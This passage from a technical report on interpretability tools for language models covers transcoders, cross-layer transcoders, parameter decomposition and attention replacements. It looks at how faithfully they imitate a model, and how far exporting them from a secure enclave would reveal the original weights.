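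The adapters disagreed with the original on 9 to 14% of tokens, so they had practically no chance of reproducing a 4,000-token answer, yet they solved many of the same kinds of problems. Hu and colleagues also removed about 5,600 features associated with words such as "wait". Answers became less than half as long, and accuracy stayed the same on three of the four benchmarks but fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025.

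Longer answers give harmful errors more chances to occur. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a mistake from which the model never recovered, a 200-token answer would avoid such mistakes with probability 0.82 and a 4,000-token answer with probability 0.02. A model that checks its work would do better, and one that repeats its mistakes might do worse. The sparsest adapter got stuck repeating itself on 27% of its AIME answers but only 4% of its answers on MATH-500, an easier benchmark with shorter answers. Difficulty may explain part of the gap. Hu and colleagues suspect that repetition occurred mostly on questions the models would have failed anyway, since accuracy varied much less than the repetition rate.

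An agent task with hundreds of steps would be an even harder test, and the rate of unrecoverable mistakes in a full replacement language model is unknown.

### Which abilities would probably fail first

No study has measured the order in which a replacement model's abilities fail as its transcoders get worse, so the best available guide is inference from how transcoders work. Rare knowledge seems vulnerable, because MLPs help retrieve facts and a transcoder has too few features to cover every rare concept.

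Limited training text adds to the problem. Suppose a fact matters once in every 10 billion tokens. If the original model was trained on 10 trillion tokens and the CLT on 3 billion, the fact would have come up about a thousand times in the original's training but probably never in the CLT's. The CLT would then have had no chance to learn to imitate the computation that uses it.

Shabalin and Piotrowski, however, found that transcoders can learn uncommon phrases. They looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases, using 1,500 phrases from web text. In 76% of cases they found a transcoder feature that responded most strongly to the right phrase, but they found almost no single neurons that did. Each phrase is uncommon, so transcoders clearly do learn many specific things. But a phrase that turns up in a sample of web text is still far more common than an obscure fact, and a feature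 must do more than detect a phrase to supply the right continuation. The losses might therefore begin with knowledge much rarer than these phrases.

Multi-step reasoning is also likely to degrade early. To name the capital of the country where the Danube rises, a model has to get from the river to Germany and from Germany to Berlin. If each step independently survived replacement 80% of the time, both would survive 64% of the time, and a chain of five such steps would survive 33% of the time. Models often carry out steps like these in their middle layers, where *Cross-Layer TopK* found reconstruction errors above 40%. Having the model write out the steps could help, because the attention layers can then read each intermediate answer back from the text, but it also makes the output longer.

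Fluent grammar, common facts, and the general topic and tone of a reply would probably last longer, because they depend on patterns that occur constantly in the training text and a rough match is often good enough. FLUX.1's images kept their composition but lost fine detail, which fits this expectation, though an analogy between pictures and text is weak evidence. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a closer parallel, most of the reduced models' text seemed similar to the original's, even at losses that correspond to 8 to 27% of the compute. A short sample of fluent text from a replacement model would therefore be poor evidence of how much knowledge it retains.

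Safety behavior might fail early too. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a scrambled request for password-searching code depended largely on computation that its CLT missed. If that pattern is common, a full replacement model could answer some requests that the original would refuse, while keeping enough knowledge to make the answers useful. Neither average loss nor a mathematics benchmark would reveal this.

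## Do transcoders work the way the original MLPs do, and do they reveal the weights?

Ameisen and colleagues warn that even zero error on the training text wouldn't prove that transcoders compute the same function as the original MLPs. Training constrains a transcoder only on the vectors that the training text produces.

Suppose, for example, that one entry of the residual stream marks French text, another marks accented letters, and the two are always equal in the training text. An original neuron reads the first entry, and a transcoder feature reads the second, so their activations match on every training token. On French text without accents, the two entries are (1, 0), so the neuron activates and the feature doesn't. The feature also doesn't reveal the neuron's weights, because the neuron's encoder vector is (1, 0) and the feature's is (0, 1), which are perpendicular.

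Ameisen and colleagues train on varied text and match the output of every MLP rather than only the final prediction. They hope both choices make such mismatches rarer, but neither rules them out, so researchers have to test for them.

### Disturbing both models in the same way

To test for mismatches between their 18-layer model and its local replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns in both, added the same vector to the residual stream at one token position, and measured how much each later layer's activations changed. They used vectors in random directions, features' encoder vectors, and vectors produced by changing an earlier feature. The last type is the most like what happens in normal use.

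One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared length of their difference is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times the squared length of either one. So the two models respond with roughly equal strength at that layer, in directions about 37 degrees apart.

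Over further layers, the responses gradually diverge in direction, and their sizes can become very different. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen rescaling factors cause much of the difference in size, because the original model can damp a disturbance by recomputing these factors, while the local model keeps them fixed. The full replacement model also recomputes them, so it may not have this problem.

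Larger CLTs reconstructed MLP outputs more accurately than small ones, but their responses to disturbances matched the original's slightly less well. Ordinary transcoders matched directions about as well as CLTs did. The transcoders' error was lower one layer later, but it built up slightly faster in the largest sets.

A coarser test gave better results. On 20 prompts, the team switched off each feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence the circuit chart predicted, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. But part of this agreement is automatic, because with attention frozen, the transcoders' own vectors nearly determine one feature's direct effect on another. The test is therefore informative mainly about indirect effects, where one feature changes a second, which changes a third. The team also often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal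 values, not just to zero, before the model's prediction changed much, so the features evidently captured only part of the mechanisms they belonged to.

These results support using circuit charts to form hypotheses and then checking them on the original model, which means working inside the enclave.

### Do CLTs skip steps?

A CLT can depart from the original model's computation in another way, because an early feature can write directly to a much later layer. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the model completes the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With ordinary transcoders, the chart contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The CLT replaces this chain with features at layer 1, which makes the chart much easier to read. But the ordinary transcoders also show Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other. The CLT's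 chart can't show this interaction, so if it also happens in the original model, the CLT misrepresents the computation.

Critics of CLTs argue that the training loss encourages such shortcuts. The sparsity penalty for a feature, $\tanh(c\,\lVert W \rVert\, a)$, depends on the joint length $\lVert W \rVert$ of its decoder vectors. Suppose $c \times a$ is 1 and every decoder vector has length 1. The penalty is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 for a feature that writes to one layer. A feature that writes to four layers has a joint length of √4 = 2, so its penalty is tanh(2) ≈ 0.96, compared with about 3.05 for four separate features. TopK limits only the number of active features, so the extra decoder vectors add no penalty. When an early feature can predict the output of a later MLP, both methods therefore favor using it over a later feature that follows the original model's intermediate step.

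They demonstrate this with a model small enough to build by hand. It has four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and has to determine whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first MLP computes

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

and the second combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

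If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and if $c$ and $d$ differ, either $g$ or $h$ is 1. The answer $i$ is therefore 1 only when both pairs differ.

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both MLPs perfectly, but all eight of its working features were at the first layer. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations whose answer is 1, and wrote that answer directly into the second MLP's output. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table, while ordinary transcoders trained on the same model kept the second step.

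One of several objections to this argument is that the toy case would be more convincing if the CLT also gave wrong outputs on inputs other than 1 and −1. The CLT's critics agree that this is worth testing, but reply that faithfulness requires more than correct outputs, since two models might multiply numbers by different methods and always get the same answers. The objector cares about a difference in method only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs.

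Such inputs are easy to find for a lookup table built by hand. Its four features could be $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ and the three versions that reverse the sign of $a-b$, $c-d$, or both. Their sum gives the right $i$ on all 16 inputs. When $a$ is 2, $b$ is −1, and $c$ and $d$ are 1, the original computes $e$ = 2 and $i$ = 1, but all four features give 0. The table has zero error on its training data but is wrong on this new input, as Ameisen and colleagues warned could happen.

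Another objection is that a single layer can compute this function, so it may not matter that the CLT uses only one. The critics reply that a CLT is meant to show how the original works, and the original uses two steps. For export, a shortcut that gives the right answers makes the set less useful for research but not a worse copy.

Evidence from real models is less conclusive. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The critics also studied how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software license, which includes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Ordinary transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these features changed "sell" to "selling", even in an invented license. The CLT had no such features,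 and its chart suggested that the model had only memorized the text.

This might be just one missing feature. The critics answer that the loss makes such omissions systematic, but they acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit and that the extra step may be an artifact of the ordinary transcoders. The concentration in early layers isn't universal, since the CLT for Qwen3-8B described earlier kept 12 to 14 active features in most middle layers. The critics propose penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately, so that writing to four layers would incur about four times the penalty. Somebody tried a version of this on Qwen3 models and saw little change in how features were spread across layers, so the penalty may not fully explain the concentration.

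### A language model with known MLP vectors

The toy case has a known answer but doesn't process language. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a language model that also has a known answer. The model has five layers and writes simple children's stories. Exactly eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP are active on any token, so the MLP already has the form of a transcoder, and researchers can compare a transcoder's vectors directly with the MLP's own.

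They trained a transcoder on the middle layer's MLP, with as many features as the MLP has neurons and the same number active, so it could in principle have copied the MLP exactly. The transcoder left only about 1% of the variance unexplained, but its vectors were far from exact copies of the neurons' vectors. For each neuron, they found the encoder vector closest to its input vector and, separately, the decoder vector closest to its output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.56 for inputs and 0.71 for outputs, or angles of about 56 and 45 degrees.

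That is much better than chance, since the best of 8,192 random vectors would typically have a similarity of about 0.24 in this model's 256 dimensions. The transcoder also did better than a sparse autoencoder, which reached 0.46 for the output vectors. With four or 16 active features instead of eight, the transcoder's results changed only modestly, to between 0.49 and 0.59 for inputs and between 0.66 and 0.72 for outputs.

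So a transcoder can predict an MLP almost perfectly on ordinary text without recovering its weights. Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the same layer. It did so fairly well, leaving 7.8% of the variance unexplained, but each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the original's.

Recovery may be easier or harder in a large model. Its training text is far more varied, which should separate neurons that are indistinguishable on a set of children's stories. Large models' transcoders also usually have many features per neuron, so each neuron has more chances of a close match. But most large models' neurons aren't sparse, so a transcoder can't have the same form as the MLP.

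### Neuron features

Shabalin and Piotrowski made the comparison for models with up to 27 billion parameters. Their models have gated MLPs, so they first had to give each neuron a single input direction to compare with an encoder vector. The activation of neuron $i$ is

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = W_{\mathrm{gate}}^{(i)}x, \quad u_i = W_{\mathrm{up}}^{(i)}x$$

where $\sigma$ is a smoothed version of ReLU. When $g_i$ is large, $\sigma(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$, so the activation is roughly $g_i u_i$. Its gradient is then about $u_i W_{\mathrm{gate}}^{(i)} + g_i W_{\mathrm{up}}^{(i)}$. If $g_i$ and $u_i$ have similar sizes, this points along $W_{\mathrm{up}}^{(i)} + W_{\mathrm{gate}}^{(i)}$ when $u_i$ is positive and along $W_{\mathrm{up}}^{(i)} - W_{\mathrm{gate}}^{(i)}$ when it is negative. A strongly active gated neuron therefore behaves like one of two simpler units, one for each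 sign. Each has one direction that it detects and one that it writes, just like a transcoder feature.

A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. The threshold has an empirical basis, because when Shabalin and Piotrowski plotted the similarities, most transcoders had a distinct cluster of features that each closely matched a single neuron in both encoder and decoder.

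They examined 13 public transcoder sets for models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. These are the results for Gemma 3, using the sets with 262,144 features per layer and the fewest active features:

| Model | Share of features, one late layer (0.6) | Share of activations, same layer (0.6) | Share of activations, first half of layers (0.7) | Share of activations, second half (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
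| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |

The late layer is two thirds of the way through each model. Neuron features are a minority of the features there but account for most activations, because on average they activate more than ten times as often as other features.

The rise from 57.9% to 82.8% doesn't necessarily mean that transcoders copy larger models more closely. The last column, which uses the stricter threshold and averages over many layers, shows no clear trend with size. The number of features per neuron also fell, from about 38 in the 1B model to 12 in the 27B model, so neuron features would make up a larger share of the set even if each neuron had the same number of copies. Results for other families were similar or lower. With a threshold of 0.7, neuron features made up between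 14% and 59% of activations in the second half of the layers across all 13 sets.

Neuron features also behave like their neurons. A neuron's activation usually predicts very well whether its neuron feature is active. But the feature activates only about a third as often as the neuron, so it tends to reproduce the neuron's clearer responses and miss weaker ones.

These matches can include neurons that matter for a specific skill. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neuron features for these neurons in public transcoders. Removing the features' contributions cut the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, while removing those of less closely aligned features had no strong effect.

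The share of activations doesn't show how many of the original neurons have a copy. To measure that, they trained transcoders of different widths on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted the neurons whose output vector matched at least one feature's decoder:

| Features in the transcoder | Neurons matched at 0.7 | Neurons matched at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 78% | 56% |
| 65,000 | 87% | 72% |
| 128,000 | 90% | 78% |
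| 256,000 | 93% | 86% |
| 1 million | 93% | 85% |

Coverage stops improving at about 256,000 features, or 25 per neuron. The test is also lenient, because it ignores the encoders. With 256,000 features, about 14,200 matched a neuron in both the encoder and the decoder. The layer's 10,240 neurons count as 20,480 units when each sign is counted separately, so at most 69% of the units had a full match, and fewer if several features matched the same unit.

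### What the other features represent

Most features in a set aren't neuron features. If they represented real parts of the MLP's computation, a second training run should find many of them again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as stable if the other run had a feature whose encoder and decoder similarity to it was above 0.7.

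Of 256,000 features, about 20,400 (roughly 8%) were stable, and 12,600 of these were neuron features. Increasing the width to 1 million added only 1,600 stable features. Many of the unstable features had hardly been trained. Their encoder vectors had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, so part of such a set is noise left over from initialization.

JumpReLU transcoders are an exception. At the same width, about 67,000 features were stable but only 13,000 were neuron features, and most working features moved well away from their starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what the other stable features represent. Gemma Scope 2 and Anthropic's CLTs use JumpReLU, so the TopK results don't establish that everything except neuron features is arbitrary.

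Another test compares how a transcoder and its MLP respond to small changes in their input. The *Jacobian* is a matrix that gives the change in each entry of the output per unit change in each entry of the input. Feature A in the earlier toy transcoder had the encoder (0, 0, 1) and the decoder (0.2, 0, −0.4). While it is active, raising the third input entry by 0.1 changes the output by (0.02, 0, −0.04). A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of such contributions from its active features:

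$$J = \sum_{f\ \mathrm{active}} d_f\, e_f^{\top}$$

Here $e_f$ and $d_f$ are the encoder and decoder vectors of feature $f$. *Jacobian alignment* is the cosine similarity between this matrix and the MLP's own Jacobian, with each flattened into a vector. It can be low even when the outputs match well, just as a staircase can stay close to a ramp although each step is flat.

For the public transcoder on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment was about 0.3. Neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. The pattern was similar for larger Gemma 3 models, except in the last few layers.

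A sparse transcoder can't reach 1 on this test because, with about 50 active features, its Jacobian has rank at most about 50, while the model has 2,560 dimensions. But sparsity explains only part of the gap, because the original neurons, limited to the same number of active units, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder in late layers.

The alignment of 0.3 in the Jacobian test and the similarity of 0.8 in Anthropic's perturbation tests don't necessarily conflict, because the tests measure different things. The Jacobian test isolates one MLP. In the perturbation tests, the disturbance also travels through the residual stream and frozen attention, which the original and replacement models share, and this probably raises their agreement. The tests also used different models and different kinds of transcoder.

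Jacobian alignment is a limited measure of faithfulness because it covers only small changes to the input. A feature that detects a rare phrase could contribute usefully without matching the MLP's slope at any particular token. Shabalin and Piotrowski found many such phrase features, but are unsure whether the original model represents the concepts that appear only in transcoders.

They also looked briefly at two public CLTs. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't follow the original computation, which would fit the critics' argument. But we would also expect this pattern if several layers really do build up one concept together, because a feature that represents their joint work shouldn't match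 a neuron in any one of them.

### What this discloses about the weights

A full set of ordinary transcoders can therefore contain approximate copies of many original neurons, especially in later layers. These copies are unintentional, since training uses only recorded inputs and outputs.

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is only a rough match. The angle is about 46 degrees, and about half of the feature vector's squared length (0.7² = 0.49) lies along the neuron's true direction, compared with 81% at a similarity of 0.9. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, 0.7 is far too high to occur by chance, so the feature and the neuron are related, but the feature's vectors wouldn't necessarily work if pasted into the original MLP. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a feature with a high score may still respond or write with the wrong strength.

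A neuron in a gated MLP has three weight vectors, but a feature has only two. A recipient who had good features for both signs of a neuron could estimate all three, because adding the two input directions gives a multiple of $W_{\mathrm{up}}^{(i)}$ and subtracting them gives a multiple of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}^{(i)}$. The recipient would need to know that the two features belong together and how to scale them, and any error in the features would carry over to the estimates.

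The copies are also hard to find. Shabalin and Piotrowski identified neuron features by comparing every feature with the true weights, which a recipient wouldn't have. The features are unlabeled, and in most Gemma 3 sets the great majority aren't neuron features.

A recipient would still have some clues about which features are neuron features, because these activate more often and tend to reappear across training runs. In the TopK transcoders with 256,000 features, about 5% of all features were neuron features, compared with 62% of those that appeared in both runs. Exporting two sets trained from different starting points could therefore disclose more about the weights than exporting one. Comparing runs would help much less with JumpReLU, where at most a fifth of the features that appeared in both runs were neuron features.

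How the encoders are initialized matters even more. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized them with the original neurons' directions, as they did for the mixture-of-experts layer, training mostly preserved the match. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, this initialization raised the share of features whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron from 11% to 92%. It has legitimate benefits, such as faster training and fewer dead features, but it copies weights into the transcoder before training begins. Before approving an export, a reviewer should therefore ask how the transcoders were initialized and what text they were trained on. The reviewer could also compare the finished vectors with the true weights.

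It is less clear whether a developer could remove the neuron features from a set and release the rest. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test this rigorously, but they believe features need some alignment with neurons to work. In the late layers of Gemma 3, removing the neuron features would also eliminate nearly all the Jacobian alignment. The features that reveal the most about the weights are largely the ones that make the set useful for explaining the original model.

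### Parameter decomposition

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which appeared earlier as a rival to transcoders, takes this connection to its limit, because its pieces are parts of the weight matrices themselves. Each piece is the product of a column vector and a row vector, as in this split of a small matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

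*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* split all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a 67-million-parameter model in this way. About 10,000 pieces were in use after training, and an average of 205 mattered at each token position.

VPD sets a stricter standard of faithfulness than transcoders do. Removing a piece that doesn't matter for a token, wholly or partly and in any combination with other unneeded pieces, should leave the prediction unchanged. During training, the method searches for the combinations whose removal changes the prediction most, and adjusts the pieces to reduce that change. This only partly works. The worst combination found after 20 steps of searching gave a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's predictions. After 160 steps it was 25, so large that the predictions no longer resembled the original's.

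The pieces and a small remainder add up to the original matrices, so anyone who has them can recover all 24 exactly. Even without the remainder, the sum is close because the training loss pushes it toward the true weights. The team left out the embedding and output matrices, so a recipient would still need those but would have everything else, including the attention layers.

No known calculation turns a transcoder set's encoders and decoders into the original matrices, and a recipient can't tell from the set alone how close any feature is to a neuron. A complete parameter decomposition does reveal the original matrices, so a request to export one should count as a request for the weights, even though the decomposition may look much like a transcoder set and serve a similar purpose. Researchers could still export descriptions of the decomposition's pieces and records of which ones mattered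 on which tokens, because neither contains the vectors themselves.

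## What can the transcoders do without the attention layers?

Transcoders cover only the MLPs, whereas a parameter decomposition can cover the attention layers. The full replacement model also uses the original model's attention layers, its embedding and output matrices, and the learned numbers in its rescaling steps. None of these would leave the enclave unless the researchers asked for them too.

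### The missing parts and their size

Llama 3.2 1B is a useful example for comparing the size of the missing parts with that of the MLPs. Each of its attention layers has 32 *heads*, and each head computes its own attention pattern. Each head uses query, key, value and output matrices. Across all 32 heads, the query and output matrices are each 2,048 × 2,048. The key and value matrices are each only 512 × 2,048, because each group of four heads shares one set of keys and values. The model uses a single matrix both to embed the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary and to score them at the end.

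| Component | Calculation | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs | 16 × 3 × 2,048 × 8,192 | 805 million | 65% |
| Embedding and output matrix | 128,256 × 2,048 | 263 million | 21% |
| Attention layers | 16 × (2 × 2,048 × 2,048 + 2 × 512 × 2,048) | 168 million | 14% |
| Rescaling steps | 33 × 2,048 | 0.07 million | Under 0.01% |

The embeddings have a large share of the parameters because the model is small but has a large vocabulary. In Gemma 3 27B, the MLPs have about 80% of the parameters, the attention layers 15% and the embeddings 5%. In both models, transcoders imitate the MLPs, which are the largest part, and leave out the attention layers, which are much smaller.

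The attention layers are more important than their size suggests. If a recipient had everything else and skipped them, each token's vector would start as that token's embedding, and the transcoders would add to it without any input from other positions. The last "the" would therefore end up with the same vector in "The cat sat on the" as in "She paid the". Its position would make no difference either, because Llama encodes word order inside its attention layers. The model would be equivalent to a table with one row of predictions for each of the 128,256 tokens.

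No such table can beat a count of which token follows which, and this one would probably do much worse. The transcoders were trained on vectors that already included attention's output. In the toy example from earlier, the residual stream entered the block as (1, 0, 2), and attention added (0, 1, 0) to encode that a cat was doing the sitting. A feature with the encoder vector (0, 1, 0) would score 1 in the original model and 0 here. The next layer's input would then lack that feature's contribution, as well as the output of the next layer's own attention.

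### Where to read and what to carry

An attention head does two jobs. It chooses which earlier positions to read from, and it determines what to carry over from them. For a head whose query and key vectors have $d$ entries, the calculation at position $i$ is:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

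Here $x_i$ is the vector at the reading position and $x_j$ is the vector at the same or an earlier position. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, produce a score $s_{ij}$ for each pair. The second formula turns the scores into the attention pattern, which consists of positive weights that add up to one. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what the head adds to the residual stream. Researchers call the part of the head that computes the attention pattern the QK circuit, and the part that determines what the head adds the OV circuit.

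Suppose a head can read from only two tokens, "Sally" and "sad", with scores of 3 and 0. Since $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^0 = 1$, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, and the head carries over almost only "Sally". If both scores were 0, it would carry over an equal mixture of the two, even though the OV circuit hadn't changed.

The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues explain only part of what attention does. Because attention patterns are frozen, a graph can trace information through a head's OV circuit from one token to another, but it can't explain why the head attended to the source token. They report that this gap makes the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

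### When the choice of where to read is the whole answer

One of those prompts is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". This is *induction*, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeats what followed it. The CLT's chart runs directly from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the prediction. It attributes the prediction to the presence of "Sally" in the text, but doesn't show why the model chose "Sally" over other words in the text, such as "visiting" or "sad".

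*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) filled in the missing step. A first group of heads links "Sally" back to the "Aunt" just before it, because features for first names match features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." These heads add to the "Sally" token the information that it is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular, and carry "Sally" forward. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of 3 to 10% of Haiku's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The intervention removed information the heads used to find the right token, without directly changing the MLPs.

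The same gap appears in a multiple-choice question, a task closer to what people use models for. Asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers B. In the chart of Ameisen and colleagues, this answer comes from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The step that matters, how the model chose 1945, is missing from the chart.

Here, too, Kamath and colleagues found the step in the attention pattern. Features for "correct answer" are active on the 1945 option, B. Certain heads tend to read from tokens with these features in any context, and more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening the features on B and adding them to A or C changed which answer the model gave. The MLPs may well help produce these features, but the researchers couldn't fully trace how they form, because reconstruction errors hid the inputs from other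 tokens. A transcoder set might therefore contain the features that mark 1945 as correct but provide no way to use them to produce the letter B.

Attention can also do some of the reasoning itself. When Haiku has to say whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend to "banana" when the stated color fits and others when it clashes, and their outputs lead to "Yes" or "No". The researchers had expected Haiku to work out the banana's color and compare it with the word in the question, but they found no clear sign of this. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the heads' inputs was enough to flip the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads help to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. So the query and key matrices contain some of the model's knowledge about which things go together, and a set of transcoders does not include that knowledge.

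To get these results, Kamath and colleagues split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. If feature $f$ is active at the reading position with strength $a_f$ and vector $d_f$, and feature $g$ is active at the other position with strength $b_g$ and vector $d_g$, the pair contributes

$$a_f\, b_g\, \frac{(W_Q d_f)\cdot(W_K d_g)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

With 100 active features at each position, a single attention score has 10,000 such contributions, though a few often dominate. The calculation requires the original model's query and key matrices, so researchers who had only the transcoders couldn't repeat it on either example.

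### What each export package can run

Researchers could ask for transcoders alone or with various additions. The last column of this table gives the share of Llama 3.2 1B's parameters that a recipient would get as exact copies:

| Added to the transcoders | Runs on new text? | Original parameters included |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | None |
| Recorded activations | No | None |
| Frozen attention patterns | No, only on the recorded prompts | None, or 7% with the value and output matrices |
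| Original attention layers, embeddings and rescaling numbers | Yes | 35% |
| Sparse attention replacements, embeddings and rescaling numbers | Yes | 21%, plus any attention weights copied in training |

With only the transcoders, a recipient can feed any vector into one and get a prediction, but has no source of realistic vectors. Without the embedding matrix, even the first layer has no input. The recipient can still study the features' own vectors. Multiplying an early feature's decoder vector by a later feature's encoder vector shows how strongly the first would activate the second at the same position. Ameisen and colleagues found most such connections hard to interpret, partly because this calculation leaves out every connection that runs through attention. People name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it or the tokens it makes more likely, which requires the running model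 or its output matrix. The team would therefore have to collect the names inside the enclave and export them with the transcoders.

**Transcoders with recorded activations.** If the team also exports the vectors that entered each MLP on some set of texts, the recipient can run every transcoder on them and see which features activate. This is enough to check, for example, a claim that a certain feature responds to medical terms. With the MLPs' true outputs, the recipient can also measure reconstruction error. The recordings are large. *CLT-Forge* reported about 67 kilobytes per token before compression, so a 1,000-token document would take up about 67 megabytes.

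This package still can't produce new tokens. The recipient also can't switch off a feature and follow the effects through the rest of the model, because those effects pass through the missing attention layers. Beyond checking, the recordings could also be used to train a new attention layer, because they include vectors from before and after the original.

**Transcoders with frozen attention patterns.** The attention patterns for one prompt are small. Llama 3.2 1B has 512 heads, and on a 100-token prompt each head has 5,050 attention weights, one for each pair of a position and itself or an earlier position, for a total of about 2.6 million numbers. But the patterns show only which positions each head attended to. To compute what information each head moved from those positions, the recipient also needs the value and output matrices, which have 84 million parameters, half of the attention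 layers' total.

A more cautious team could keep those matrices in the enclave and export only the connection strengths between features on each prompt, in effect a large circuit diagram. Either export, combined with the error corrections, gives the recipient a local replacement model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) says that such a model matches the original "only on the given input".

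Even on the input where the attention patterns were recorded, a replacement model with frozen patterns can mispredict the effect of changing a feature. In the original model, moving the "correct answer" features from 1945 (option B) to another option redirects the heads that choose the letter. With frozen patterns, those heads keep reading from B. Frozen patterns also prevent heads from compensating for one another. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect when they froze the patterns of all the others. They suspect that when one head stops reading from "Sally", a later head normally starts. Someone who worked only with frozen patterns could therefore overestimate how much depends on any one head.

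The transcoders, the original attention layers, the embedding matrix and the rescaling numbers together form the full replacement model, so the earlier results for full replacement apply to this package. Releasing it would let researchers explain attention patterns on new prompts outside the enclave. But for Llama 3.2 1B, it would also give them 431 million of the original parameters exactly, so a developer who refuses to release weights would be releasing more than a third of them.

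Making attention easier to read doesn't change this. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes further training that makes a finished model's attention heads read from very few positions. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, the method cut the connections between positions to about 0.4% while keeping the original loss. On a 100-token prompt, that leaves about 20 of a head's 5,050 possible connections. The resulting model is much simpler to study, but its attention matrices are still the developer's, slightly adjusted.

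### Building a stand-in for attention

The remaining option is to train replacements for the attention layers as well. This is harder than replacing MLPs, because an attention replacement has to learn both which token positions to read from and what information to move from them.

Anthropic's researchers tried several methods. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe training a very wide attention layer, with many simple heads, to reproduce the output of an original one. Some of its heads were interpretable, including a few that seemed to perform induction, but the team couldn't solve the training problems. They judged that the approach could probably work, though apparently not easily.

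Jermyn and colleagues had more success with *multitoken transcoders*. Each feature in one of these detects something at an earlier position and writes the result at a later one, using a weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns to move it. A multitoken transcoder therefore can't run without the original model, which determines where it reads. They also tried to predict the attention patterns from pairs of simple query and key features, but struggled to get the error below about 25% with a reasonable number of active features. Nearly all of the prediction came from about a thousand induction features, and adding more didn't help.

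Errors also build up when attention is replaced. Kamath and colleagues report that with both multitoken transcoders and sparse autoencoders on attention outputs, error accumulated in the residual stream from layer to layer until error corrections dominated their graphs. They instead kept the original attention heads and put autoencoders on the residual stream.

The most developed stand-in is *low-rank sparse attention*, or Lorsa, from He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. It addresses a problem like the one with neurons. A single head may do several unrelated jobs, and a single job may be spread over several heads. Lorsa replaces an attention layer with thousands of narrow heads, only a few of which are active at each position. Head $h$ computes one number at position $i$, and the layer adds up the contributions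 of the $K$ heads with the largest numbers:

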